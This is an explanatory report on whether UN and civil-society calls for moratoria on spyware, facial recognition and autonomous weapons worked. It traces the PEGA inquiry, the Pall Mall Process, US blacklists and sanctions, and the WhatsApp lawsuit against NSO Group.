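# What Happened After Calls for Moratoria on Spyware, Facial Recognition and Autonomous Weapons

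## What is a nonbinding call for a moratorium, and how can one tell whether it worked?

A moratorium halts an activity until a set date or until someone meets a set condition. A moratorium call is a public request for others to adopt one. Since 2013, UN experts, UN officials and civil-society groups have made such calls about autonomous weapons, commercial spyware and facial recognition. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Commercial spyware is software that private firms sell, mostly to governments, and that secretly takes data from a phone or computer. Facial recognition software matches a face, seen live or in a recording, to stored images. The calls were nonbinding, meaning that no state or company had a legal duty to comply.

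The effect of such a call is hard to judge. A government that ignores it breaks no law, so other governments have no breach to point to, as they would if it had violated a treaty. A government that does stop may have reasons unrelated to the call. Judging the call therefore requires finding out what people did afterwards and, separately, why they did it.

### Soft law, bans, pledges and export restrictions

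Moratorium calls are a form of soft law, meaning norms that states or companies agree to follow, or that others ask them to follow, but that no court can enforce as law. UN recommendations and resolutions, codes of conduct and company pledges are all soft law. The *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) gives further examples from disarmament, such as information sharing between governments and confidence-building measures.

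Legal scholars disagree about where soft law stops and ordinary politics begins. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, count a nonbinding text as soft law if it interprets a binding rule or is a promise that leads others to expect certain conduct. They describe a spectrum from treaties to purely political positions, with soft law fading out as commitments weaken. One of their hard cases is SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet arms treaty that the United States never ratified. Both governments kept to its limits for several years, each on condition that the other did, and it is debatable whether that was soft law or a political choice.

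On this spectrum a moratorium call sits near the political end, because an expert's recommendation doesn't commit any state to anything. It can claim to be law-like because it rests on treaties. David Kaye, then the UN expert on freedom of expression, argued in his report to the UN Human Rights Council, *Surveillance and human rights* (2019), that much surveillance already violated binding human rights law, and he asked for a halt until governments could show they were using the tools legitimately. Kaye also pointed to a stronger kind of soft law, the code of conduct for private security companies. That code is nonbinding too, but companies must pass certification and audits to belong to the association that runs it, whereas a moratorium call has no members to audit or expel.

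Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no planned end. People often confuse the two. UN News (2019) reported that Kaye had asked for surveillance technology to be "banned immediately until" effective controls existed, which describes a moratorium. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, asked for both in a June 2020 report on peaceful protest. It told states never to use facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters, which is a ban, and two paragraphs later asked for a moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful assemblies generally. The ban would still apply even if a state met every condition for lifting the moratorium.

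A company pledge is a firm's promise about its own conduct. The firm writes the terms, can make the halt temporary or permanent, and can usually withdraw it without asking anyone. An export restriction is legally binding on exporters. A government refuses licences to sell a product abroad, or attaches conditions to them, but this does not restrict use at home. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, exporting states agree on lists of arms and sensitive goods to control. Kaye, quoted in WorldECR's *Rapporteur calls for moratorium on spyware sales* (2019), described the arrangement as non-binding, and its lists take effect only where national governments enforce them. Export licensing is also one of the main ways a state could carry out a moratorium on sales, since it need only stop granting licences.

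### Who makes the calls

Special rapporteurs made the earliest of the calls considered here. These are independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council, a body of member states, appoints to report on a subject. According to GAO's *Independent Human Rights Experts*, a 2025 review by the audit office of the US Congress, they serve for six years at most, are not UN staff and receive no UN pay. They visit countries, write to governments about alleged violations and publish studies, but have no power to bind anyone.

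The High Commissioner for Human Rights, who heads OHCHR, holds the rank of UN under-secretary-general. The post has more standing than a rapporteur's but little more legal power. Under the General Assembly resolution that created it, *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), the High Commissioner makes recommendations to UN bodies, advises states on request, and engages in dialogue with all governments while respecting their sovereignty.

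The General Assembly itself can call for a moratorium. Under the Charter of the United Nations, it may make recommendations to member states, including on disarmament, and recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting. Such a resolution does not oblige states to act. But because governments vote on it, the resolution, unlike an expert's report, is already evidence of what some governments say they want.

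Campaign coalitions have no formal authority and rely on numbers, expertise and publicity. On 27 July 2021 a coalition asked all states to halt the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology. Article 19, a signatory, published the text as *Joint open letter by civil society organizations and independent experts* (2021). BHRRC's *Joint open letter by civil society organizations & independent experts* (2021) lists 146 organisations and 28 experts for the first version; Amnesty International's *Joint open letter by civil society organizations and independent experts* lists 156 and 26. Kaye, by then out of office, also signed, so the UN calls and the campaign calls did not come from wholly separate groups.

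Regulators sometimes also call for a halt. In June 2021 two European Union privacy bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, commented on the draft of the EU's AI Act in their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). Fortune (2021) reported that their heads wanted "a general ban" on facial recognition in publicly accessible places. Strictly, this was a call for a ban rather than a moratorium, but it belongs in the same history because it sought to stop the same activity.

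### The parts of a call

Every call has an addressee, an activity to stop, a technology it covers and an exit condition that must be met before the moratorium ends. Heyns wanted a halt to "at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of autonomous weapons until there was an international agreement on how to treat them. Six years later Kaye asked for an "immediate moratorium on the export, sale, transfer, use or servicing" of surveillance tools from private firms until safeguards that met human rights standards were working.

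The two calls look alike but differ in nearly every part. Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to pass his main request on to all states, then repeated it to states directly. Kaye addressed his call only to states. He made separate recommendations to spyware companies about checks on customers and contract terms, but did not ask them to stop selling. A government that kept licensing spyware sales was therefore defying the moratorium call, but the company making those sales was not.

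Heyns left research and development out of his moratorium, though he had listed them elsewhere in the report among the things arms control can restrict. Laboratories could continue this work, at least on a plain reading. Kaye's list of activities varies. His formal recommendation has the five quoted above, his introduction mentions only sale and transfer, and the press release from the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression (2019) has sale, transfer and use. A state that stopped exporting spyware but kept using it would satisfy the version in the introduction but not the other two.

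The technologies were also at different stages. In 2013 the governments able to build autonomous weapons officially said they did not envisage using them. Heyns was asking states not to begin, so a state's inaction would not show whether his call had influenced it. Kaye was asking people to stop something they were already doing. He cited an estimate by the campaign group Privacy International that more than five hundred companies were selling surveillance products to governments in 2016. His call extended beyond phone hacking to tools such as facial recognition and devices that imitate mobile phone masts, but it excluded tools that governments had built for themselves.

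The conditions for ending a moratorium matter most for what comes later. The weapons moratorium was to last until there was an international agreement, so no single state could properly end it. Kaye did not specify whether each country could adopt its own safeguards or all had to wait for a common regime. OHCHR's 2020 conditions were much more exact. Authorities had to show that they complied with privacy rules and that the technology had no serious problems of accuracy or discrimination. They also had to adopt five measures, including independent oversight and strict data protection laws. An outsider could check most of these conditions country by country. In September 2021, the High Commissioner reused them in a report on artificial intelligence to the UN Human Rights Council, which called for a wider moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, the identification of people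 at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

| Date | Author | Addressee | What should stop | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Heyns, special rapporteur on executions | All states, through the Human Rights Council | Testing, production, transfer, use and other handling of autonomous weapons | An international framework that states have agreed |
| May 2019 | David Kaye, special rapporteur on freedom of expression, to the UN Human Rights Council | States | Export, sale, transfer, use and servicing of private surveillance tools | Safeguards that comply with human rights |
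| June 2020 | High Commissioner, through OHCHR | States | Facial recognition at peaceful assemblies | Proof of privacy compliance, accuracy and non-discrimination, plus five safeguards |
| June 2021 | EDPB and EDPS | EU lawmakers | Facial recognition in publicly accessible places | None, since this was a call for a ban |
| July 2021 | Coalition including Article 19 | All states | Sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology | At a minimum: laws with remedies for victims, limits on government purchasing, and participation in international standard-setting |
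| September 2021 | High Commissioner, to the UN Human Rights Council | States | Sale and use of high-risk AI; remote biometric recognition in public | Adequate safeguards for AI; the 2020 conditions for biometric recognition |

### Grading the outcome

One can grade what happened after a call on a scale of five steps:

1. Discussed: a government, parliament or company takes up the proposal on the record.
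2. Endorsed in words: someone with the power to stop the activity states support for stopping it.
3. Turned into a rule or policy: a law, licensing decision, military directive or written company policy puts at least part of the halt into effect on paper.
4. Followed in conduct: the activity does stop.
5. Still followed years later.

Each grade applies to a particular actor and activity, since one state may adopt a rule that its neighbour never discusses. The grades do not always follow in order. A company may quietly stop selling without a written policy, and a police force may keep using a tool that its government has suspended.

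The fourth step is the hardest to establish, especially for spyware. Kaye noted that almost everything the public knows about the spyware industry comes from researchers' forensic work and investigative reporting. If no one finds an infected phone, sales may have stopped or researchers may have missed the infections. At the fifth step, resumed activity counts against a moratorium only if the exit condition remains unmet. If a state builds the safeguards that a call demanded and then lifts its moratorium, the call has succeeded even though the activity resumes.

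### Testing for cause

A high grade shows that something changed, and the call may have had no part in it. Four tests help to decide.

The simplest test is whether the change followed the call. In November 2012, before Heyns reported, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons that Heyns described as "imposing a form of moratorium". His call cannot explain restraint that the directive had already required. Passing this test proves little, though, because a change that followed the call may have had other causes.

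A citation by the decision-maker is stronger evidence that a call worked. A minister who quotes a UN expert when announcing a suspension at least knew of the expert's advice. But citations can mislead, because officials sometimes cite a respectable source for a decision they have already made, and sometimes act on advice they would rather not acknowledge. Citations between UN documents are weaker evidence. For example, the High Commissioner's 2021 conditions refer back to OHCHR's own from 2020, which shows persistence within one office.

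Another event may explain a change better than the call does. The signatories of the July 2021 letter were reacting to the Pegasus Project, an investigation by more than 80 journalists into a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers of potential targets of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. A government that acted against NSO that autumn might have been responding to the letter or to the news stories that prompted it.

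The last test looks at comparable actors whom the call did not address. If they changed at the same time and in the same way, the change probably had a broader cause. The test is hard to apply here because five of the six calls in the table addressed states in general, which left no government to use as a comparison. The comparison has to be with companies instead, or with technologies that a call left out, such as surveillance tools that governments build for themselves.

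An invented case shows how the scale and the tests work together. Suppose a UN expert asks all governments in January to stop police from using cameras that recognise people by their walk until each country has an independent regulator. In March one country's parliament debates the idea, and members quote the expert. In April the interior minister says a pause would be sensible. In June a court frees a man police had jailed on a false match, and in July the ministry orders the cameras off, citing the judgment. Police logs show they stay off for two years. Then a new minister turns them back on, and the country still has no regulator.

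The case reaches the fourth step but fails the fifth. The expert probably caused the debate, and perhaps the minister's remark, since both came soon after the call, members quoted it, and nothing else in the story accounts for them. The July order also followed the call, but the ministry cited the court. Suppose also that shopping centres, which the expert had not addressed, switched off the same cameras that month. The judgment would then explain the order better than the call does. The call may still have made the ministry more willing to choose a suspension once the judgment came, but showing this would take the ministry's internal papers or an account from someone present when the decision was made.

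## How did states respond to the calls to halt the spyware trade?

Commercial spyware lets its operator read the messages on a phone or computer, copy files, track the owner's movements and see what they look up online. Kaye's 2019 report to the UN Human Rights Council described a case in which Ethiopian government agents sent an activist a document carrying a program called FinSpy. The program ended up on the computer of a US citizen in Maryland, where it allegedly logged his keystrokes, recorded his family's video calls and sent the results to servers in Ethiopia. Sellers often keep servicing spyware after the sale. FinSpy's maker reportedly signed annual support contracts with government clients, and Kaye wanted such servicing halted along with sales.

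Most spyware customers are governments. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a UK intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought spyware or related hacking tools and services. According to Freedom House's *How Pall Mall Process can help combat commercial spyware abuse*, at least 19 of the 48 governments it has identified as pursuing exiled dissidents abroad use commercial spyware. Governments also license exports and write the surveillance laws, so the calls had to go to them, even though this meant asking the industry's main customers to suspend the trade.

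### Kaye's report and the Council's silence

Kaye began his argument with the failure of export controls. In 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their list of controlled goods. In 2019, when the arrangement had 42 members, he judged that it had not meaningfully limited the spread of surveillance tools. Its purpose was regional and international security, and it had no guidelines on human rights. The United States had not yet adopted the 2013 additions. Israel, NSO Group's home country, applied the lists but kept its enforcement secret. In the European Union, at least nine governments had criticised a plan to bring human rights into the export rules, and the plan had stalled. Kaye also thought export controls were an imperfect solution because the problem was how governments used the tools.

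David Kaye, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, proposed a long series of reforms and accepted that they would take time. Because journalists, activists and government critics would be exposed to surveillance in the meantime, he formally asked states to halt the export, sale, transfer, use and servicing of spyware until "a human rights-compliant safeguards regime" existed.

In the body of the report, Kaye wrote that companies too should immediately stop selling, transferring and supporting the tools until they could show convincing checks against abuse, although he left this out of his formal recommendations to them. He also set a more exact test for export licences, which governments should not grant until there was convincing evidence either that the technology could be used only for lawful purposes, or that it would go only to countries where an independent judicial body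 had to authorise its use. Under the second condition, a government could have let sales resume to some countries while refusing others.

Kaye presented the report to the Council on 26 June 2019 and described a "surveillance free-for-all". The session ended on 12 July with a resolution on new digital technologies and human rights, which Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea had submitted. Computer Weekly's *UN resolution ignores special rapporteur’s call for halt to spyware sales* (2019) pointed out that the resolution cited several earlier reports and resolutions but not Kaye's report. The resolution asked the Council's Advisory Committee for a new study, to be discussed the following year.

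The omission is weak evidence that states rejected the call outright, because the resolution dealt with digital technology in general. Still, the Council had appointed Kaye, and the subject fell within his remit. Nick Dearden of the campaign group Global Justice Now told Computer Weekly that too many countries were either making money from the tools or using them. Trade figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. The UK, which agreed to the resolution, exported telecommunications interception equipment to at least 20 countries in 2018, including Singapore and South Korea, which were among the resolution's sponsors. However, interception equipment is a broader category than phone-hacking software. The day after the session ended, Kaye said he was not "sanguine" about how governments would react.

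### Pegasus and the second round of calls

The Pegasus Project revived the debate over a moratorium in July 2021. Wahl (2023), in *EP Recommendation on Lessons Learned from Misused Spyware*, reports that Pegasus had been used against journalists, activists, lawyers and politicians in more than 50 countries. The open letter from civil-society groups and independent experts followed within days. On 12 August a group of UN experts called for a moratorium on the sale of "life-threatening" surveillance technology (cited in Amnesty International 2022). Several UN experts and well over a hundred organisations were now making much the same request that Kaye had made as a single rapporteur in 2019.

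In April 2022, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Catalina Devandas, called for an "immediate moratorium on the use of spyware technology" until there were rules for it. She was speaking at an online event held alongside a Human Rights Council session. *Stop Pegasus*, published by Access Now, a digital rights group that co-hosted the event, described her as the first state representative in the world to call for one. On the outcome scale, this is an endorsement in words.

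Catalonia's regional government also led a declaration with Access Now, for launch in Geneva on 29 September 2022. The text, which Access Now published in *Spyware* (2022), asked governments for a moratorium on the export, sale, transfer, servicing and use of privately developed surveillance tools until "rigorous human rights safeguards" were in place. Kaye had listed the same five activities, and the quoted phrase also appears in his report. These similarities are better evidence of his influence than timing alone, but they show only that campaigners and one sympathetic regional government had adopted his wording.

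Whether any state then adopted a moratorium is harder to establish, because a government that quietly stopped buying spyware would leave little public trace. Panagiotopoulos, reviewing the main diplomatic effort on spyware in July 2026, mentions no country with a moratorium in force. Some governments, including the United States, restricted particular vendors, but those measures left the vendors' competitors free to sell.

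### The European Parliament's inquiry

In March 2022, in response to the Pegasus revelations, the European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into spyware, called PEGA, which spent 14 months on hearings, studies and visits. Its rapporteur, the Dutch liberal Sophie in 't Veld, called for an immediate moratorium in her draft recommendation. The committee amended the draft before adopting it on 8 May 2023. *PEGA Committee does not go all the way on spyware regulation* (2023), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, describes the changes.

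The amended text gave member states until the end of the year to meet four conditions for using spyware:

- They had to investigate and resolve cases of abuse.
- They had to bring national law into line with international standards.
- They had to commit to involving Europol, the EU police agency, in investigations.
- They had to repeal export licences that broke EU law.

Kaye had wanted governments to stop until safeguards existed. EDRi observed that, under the committee's text, use might continue while the European Commission, the EU's executive, checked whether each country qualified. Countries that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

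The full Parliament adopted the recommendation on 15 June 2023 by 411 votes to 97, with 37 abstentions. Its supporters interpreted it differently. Greens/EFA, in *Parliament calls for end to surveillance spyware* (2023), presented it as a demand to end the use of spyware by the end of the year unless countries met the conditions. The committee's chair, the Dutch Christian Democrat Jeroen Lenaers, described it as an alternative to a ban. In *Spyware*, the Parliament's press release on the vote, he called spyware a potentially "effective tool in fighting crime" that needed judicial authorisation, independent oversight and proportionate use.

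Parliament also made recommendations to the five member states where it saw the worst problems. It urged Hungary and Poland to require independent judicial authorisation, Greece and Cyprus to repeal export licences that broke EU rules, and Spain to investigate 47 cases in which nobody knew who had authorised the spying. It also called for common EU rules on police use of spyware, notification of people under surveillance, and an independent laboratory to examine devices.

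None of this bound the Commission or the member states, and little came of it. In October 2023 the Commission told the committee's leaders that it would issue guidelines and not propose legislation, according to Agence Europe's *Spyware in EU, MEPs criticise Commission’s decision to rely on non-legislative tools*. The next month the Parliament objected formally, by 425 votes to 108, in its *Resolution on the lack of legislative follow-up by the Commission*. In a later debate, according to Paulic's *Spying on elected representatives and journalists*, the Commission defended itself by pointing to a media law that protects journalists' communications, and said member states were responsible for safeguards when they spied for national security. The EU treaties leave national security to national governments, which gave the Commission a legal reason for caution about intelligence services. It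 had less excuse on exports, where EU law already applied.

On 3 July 2026 Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that examines phones for spyware, reported that someone had infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a substitute member of the inquiry committee. The infections occurred around 21 October 2022 and on 6 and 7 March 2023, while the committee was at work. Citizen Lab did not name the government responsible and saw no sign that it was Greece's. In their *Joint Statement* (2026), EDRi and other campaign groups wrote that the EU had "failed to deliver a meaningful, EU-wide response" in the three years since the inquiry. They were still asking the Commission to reply publicly to the inquiry's recommendations and report which ones it had carried out. Members of the European Parliament had made the same complaint about the EU's response in a June 2025 debate, which Agence Europe covered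 in *Spyware scandal*.

### The Pall Mall Process

While the Parliament's proposals stalled, Britain and France took another approach, launching the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 with governments, companies, academics and civil-society groups. It covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, hackers for hire and the trade in software flaws. The participants' declaration, reproduced in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), recognised a need for "legitimate and responsible development and use" of these tools. The participants saw the problem as uncontrolled spread and irresponsible use, so they had no reason to suspend the whole trade.

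A code of practice for states followed in Paris in April 2025. The Record counted 21 countries that signed at the conference, and by October the UK government listed 27. Twenty-three are European, and the others are Ghana, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Of the five countries that the European Parliament had singled out, Greece, Hungary and Poland signed, but Cyprus and Spain did not. Costa Rica is not on the list either, and Israel and India, where important vendors are based, have stayed out of the process.

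The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is voluntary and based on the principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. It overlaps considerably with the reforms that Kaye wanted in place before the trade resumed.

| Subject | Kaye's proposal, 2019 | Pall Mall code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and use before reforms are in place | Stop | Continue, for lawful and necessary purposes |
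| Export licences | Only after a national human rights review, and only for vendors that follow UN principles on business and human rights | Take account of the risk of repression or serious abuses, "as appropriate" |
| Government use | For the most serious crimes, with approval from an independent judicial body | For lawful purposes such as national security and serious crime, with recorded authorisation and review by a court or another independent authority |
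| Government purchasing | Public or community approval and oversight | Assess vendors, and explore ways to exclude those that fall short |
| Vendors | Human rights checks as a condition of an export licence | Explore ways to encourage human rights checks |
| Victims | Legal claims against governments and companies | Procedures for redress "where necessary" |

States thus accepted much of Kaye's agenda in a weaker form, but not the halt he wanted until they had carried it out. The overlap doesn't show that his report led to the code. The drafters cited UN resolutions, including a later Council resolution on new digital technologies, but not his report. Many of the commitments are also very loose. More than a dozen of the listed practices begin with "exploring opportunities", which a government could do through discussion alone.

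No one is responsible for checking whether signatories follow the code. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that without an accountability mechanism the code was "a mere declaration of intent". She doubted that governments which see these tools as important to national security would accept such a mechanism voluntarily, but she said that drafting the code had started new debates inside governments. Britain and France run quarterly workshops for signatories and say they intend to monitor progress.

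There is little evidence so far that states have changed their conduct. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), published by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry coalition that includes Microsoft and Cisco, cites a study by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine and the Ukrainian parliament. The study found little sign that any signatory had changed how it handles these tools. Spyware companies still had a presence or technical infrastructure in seven of them, including the United States, France, Germany and Italy. This does not show a breach, since the code allows a regulated industry. The coalition also campaigns against companies that sell hacking services, so it was not a neutral reader of the study.

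On 11 November 2026 the process produced guidelines for the companies themselves. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reported that 14 governments endorsed them at a conference attended by 43 countries. The guidelines are non-binding too, and cover customer vetting, technical safeguards and monitoring for abuse. They include a limited halt, under which companies should stop sales and support where there is a credible risk of serious misuse. The company that stands to lose the contract judges that risk one customer at a time, and faces no penalty for getting it wrong. Any pressure to comply would have to come from governments that buy the tools and license their export.

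The guidelines have had only weeks to take effect, but it is already clear that following them up is difficult. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) quotes Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a US research institute, as saying that countries were acting at national level but there was no "clear and coherent way to track that".

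### The argument over lawful use

The governments argue for regulation over a halt because spyware also has proper uses. When the industry guidelines came out, the French foreign ministry said that they did not call into question uses that states consider legitimate in national security, defence, cybersecurity and the fight against organised crime. Another argument is that a halt to the private trade would fall hardest on countries that have to buy spyware. Large intelligence services can build their own hacking tools, which neither Kaye's moratorium nor the Pall Mall code covers. Martin reported that some participants in the Pall Mall talks made a similar complaint about the process itself, saying that Britain and France were seeking to restrict other states' access while championing their own spyware industries.

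Vendors have mostly defended their procedures, telling critics that they did not permit illicit use, had ways of evaluating sales to sensitive customers and obeyed export law. NSO Group said it had a business ethics committee with outside experts and might cancel work if a customer misused its products. Hacking Team, an Italian vendor, said it reviewed buyers for evidence that they would violate human rights.

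Kaye accepted that some of these efforts might be genuine but saw no reason to trust companies' claims without public disclosure. He had some grounds for doubt, since Citizen Lab had concluded that Hacking Team's outside review panel appeared to be a single law firm, and that the company did not always follow its advice. The secrecy that protects police operations also prevents outsiders from checking whether a safeguard worked. In Kouloglou's case, more than three years passed between the last known infection and its disclosure.

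Campaigners disagree about how far safeguards could ever be enough. Amnesty International UK (2023) wanted a permanent ban on "highly-invasive spyware", whose functions nobody can limit and whose use nobody can independently audit, and it included Pegasus in that group. For spyware that can be limited and audited, it asked for a temporary halt until safeguards existed. EDRi argued that many hacking methods on the market are disproportionate by nature, however strong the safeguards. If so, no government could meet the conditions for ending a moratorium on those tools, and it would be more honest to ask for a ban. If EDRi is wrong, the dispute with governments is about whether spying should continue while they build the safeguards.

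Some critics think the Pall Mall Process has already settled that dispute in the industry's favour. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told Panagiotopoulos that the process "moves us from a denialism of use to an embrace of use". In her view, governments that had once refused to discuss spyware were now agreeing on terms for using more of it.

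Others have stayed in the talks and tried to strengthen the rules. Access Now, which had campaigned with Costa Rica and Catalonia for a moratorium, pressed for mandatory kill switches that would disable the software when customers misused it. Kaye had listed kill switches among companies' duties in 2019, but Access Now failed to get them into the industry guidelines as a requirement. It said it would keep working with the process. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre, responding to the same guidelines, told Starks that states should set clear limits on use and move from voluntary guidance to "enforceable law". Two months earlier, Amirfar (2026) had also urged states to work towards a binding framework in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*. Mandatory kill switches and binding law are both stricter than anything the Pall Mall governments have accepted, but a government could adopt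 either without first stopping the trade.

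## What did restrict spyware firms, and has it lasted?

The calls did not halt the spyware trade as a whole, but some governments and courts used binding law against particular firms. The United States went furthest, using export controls, visa restrictions, sanctions and limits on its own purchasing against a few vendors between 2021 and 2024. A US court then ruled against NSO Group, and a Greek court convicted people over the abuse of another firm's spyware. Each measure applies to different people or companies and leaves much of the trade unrestricted.

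| First used | Measure | Who must comply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | US export blacklist | Suppliers of American goods and software | The vendor's sales to governments; investment in the vendor |
| March 2023 | US Executive Order 14093 | US federal agencies | Products that pass a risk test; purchases by anyone else |
| February 2024 | US visa restrictions | People in the trade and their close relatives | Work outside the United States |
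| March 2024 | US sanctions on Intellexa | Americans who might deal with the people and firms on the list | Related companies that are not on the list |
| October 2025 | WhatsApp injunction | NSO Group | Attacks through other apps; other vendors |

### Blacklists, purchasing rules and sanctions

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group and Candiru, another Israeli spyware maker, on its Entity List. American suppliers need a special licence to sell to anyone on the list. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) described the rule for the two firms as a "presumption of denial", under which officials refuse a licence unless persuaded otherwise. No spyware vendor had been on the list before, according to *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, a 2024 study of the spyware market by the Atlantic Council, a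 US think tank. In July 2023 the department added four companies from the Intellexa group, which makes the spyware Predator.

A listing makes it harder for a vendor to get American technology, but it doesn't forbid sales to foreign governments. It is hard to tell from outside how much the listing hurt NSO. The best public sign is NSO's effort to get off the list, which observers take to be its main aim in Washington. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that the company has spent close to $8 million lobbying the US government since 2020, though some of that spending came before the listing.

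Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, restricts the US government's own use of commercial spyware. Its central rule, quoted in a letter from three House Democrats to the Department of Homeland Security (Lee, Brown and Ansari, 2025), bars agencies from using a product in their operations if it significantly endangers US security or counterintelligence, or if there is a significant risk that a foreign government or person will use it improperly. Agencies can still buy products that pass this test, whereas Kaye had asked governments to stop using all private spyware until safeguards were in place.

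In September 2024, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon Solutions, another company with Israeli founders. Paragon's product, Graphite, can break into a phone without its owner clicking on a link. In October the administration stopped work on the contract to check whether it complied with the order. Work did not resume for ten months. This is one of the clearest cases of a spyware rule changing what an agency did, although it involved only one contract.

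The State Department's visa restrictions are harder to assess. A February 2024 policy allows the department to refuse visas to people involved in developing or selling commercial spyware, and to their immediate families. By that April the department had applied it to thirteen people but had not named them, so nobody outside the department can find out whether any of them left the industry.

In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, an associate named Sara Hamou and five companies. Such sanctions freeze any assets the targets hold in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. Foreign banks also tend to avoid people and companies under these sanctions. The Treasury left out five other companies in the Intellexa group, according to the Atlantic Council study. Such gaps matter because spyware firms, according to the same study, often change their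 names and corporate structure and move between countries.

Israel could in principle restrict spyware firms more than the United States can, since it licenses exports by NSO, Candiru and several other well-known vendors. Israeli press reports in November 2021 said the defence ministry had shortened its list of countries that could buy such tools. The effect on sales is not public. According to the Atlantic Council study, Israel's export control agency may track exports but does not publish the information.

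### The courts

Meta's messaging service, WhatsApp, sued NSO in October 2019 for using WhatsApp's systems to deliver Pegasus. In 2025 a jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages. Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* that the judge found the sum excessive and reduced it to about $4 million. The judge also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users.

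The injunction may be more serious for NSO than paying $4 million once, because a spyware firm that loses access to one of the world's most popular messaging apps has less to sell. NSO was appealing against the order in May 2026. In a legal filing, it described the use of Pegasus by an American law enforcement or intelligence agency as "reasonably foreseeable".

The injunction protects the users of one app, and Pegasus remains in use. In September 2026, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reported the first Pegasus infection of the year that Citizen Lab had confirmed forensically. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concluded with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus in 2026 against Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement. The finding shows that some customer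 still had a working product more than four years after the blacklisting. NSO may not have broken the injunction, though, since the attacker may have used a route other than that app.

In February 2026 a Greek court convicted a senior figure linked to Intellexa, among others, over the abuse of Predator in Greece. A conviction applies to a person rather than a company, so that person cannot escape it by registering a new firm in another country.

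Polish prosecutors have pursued the buyers of spyware. Starks (2026) reported in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that by December 2026 they had charged nine people in an inquiry into surveillance. Tusk also alleged that NSO had access to the data that Pegasus collected in Poland. NSO has long denied having any such role. If Tusk is right, a government that buys Pegasus also lets a foreign company see what its police and spies are looking at, which would give even governments that care little about dissidents a reason to avoid it.

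Greece and Poland are unusual. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes European victims who face years of litigation and get few answers, because governments treat their surveillance as a matter of national security.

### Why governments acted

The first American blacklisting came within four months of both the Pegasus Project and the joint letter, so the reasons officials gave are more useful than the timing for judging what prompted it. The Commerce Department said that NSO's customers had used its spyware to target "government officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics, and embassy workers". Michigan Public traces the Biden administration's measures to revelations that foreign governments were using spyware to abuse human rights and that it had been used on the devices of American politicians and officials. The full title of the 2023 order refers to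 commercial spyware "that Poses Risks to National Security".

The human rights half of that explanation overlaps with what Kaye and the campaigners had been saying, but the other half does not depend on them, because any government would object to foreign agencies reading its diplomats' messages.

American agencies' own conduct also suggests that Washington was not answering the moratorium calls. The FBI ran a trial of Pegasus in late 2020 and the first half of 2021. In 2022, after the United States had blacklisted some spyware suppliers, the New York Times reported that the Drug Enforcement Administration was using Graphite, made by another supplier, Paragon. A government following the calls would have suspended its own use, or at least stopped buying while it worked out safeguards.

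The US blacklist matched press exposure more closely than it matched the calls for a moratorium. Kaye and the coalition had asked for a halt across the whole private industry. The Atlantic Council study covered forty-nine vendors, and when it was published the blacklist included two of them and the Intellexa group. These were among the most notorious companies in the trade, and researchers and journalists had identified their victims. Vendors that had attracted no scandal kept selling without any American penalty.

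WhatsApp sued NSO four months after Kaye's presentation to the Human Rights Council, but it had an obvious reason of its own, since NSO had been attacking its users through its service. The order WhatsApp won applies only to that service. Israel reportedly cut its list of buyers within weeks of the American blacklisting, so pressure from Washington is a likelier cause than the UN report, which was by then two years old.

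Campaigners probably had more effect by documenting spyware abuse than by calling for a moratorium. Amnesty International and Access Now did both, and their documentation covered many countries. The Atlantic Council researchers built their starting list of vendors mainly from news media and reports by Amnesty, Citizen Lab and the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute. Governments could use the same evidence to choose targets for sanctions without accepting the moratorium that some of the investigators wanted.

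### Did the trade shrink, move or grow?

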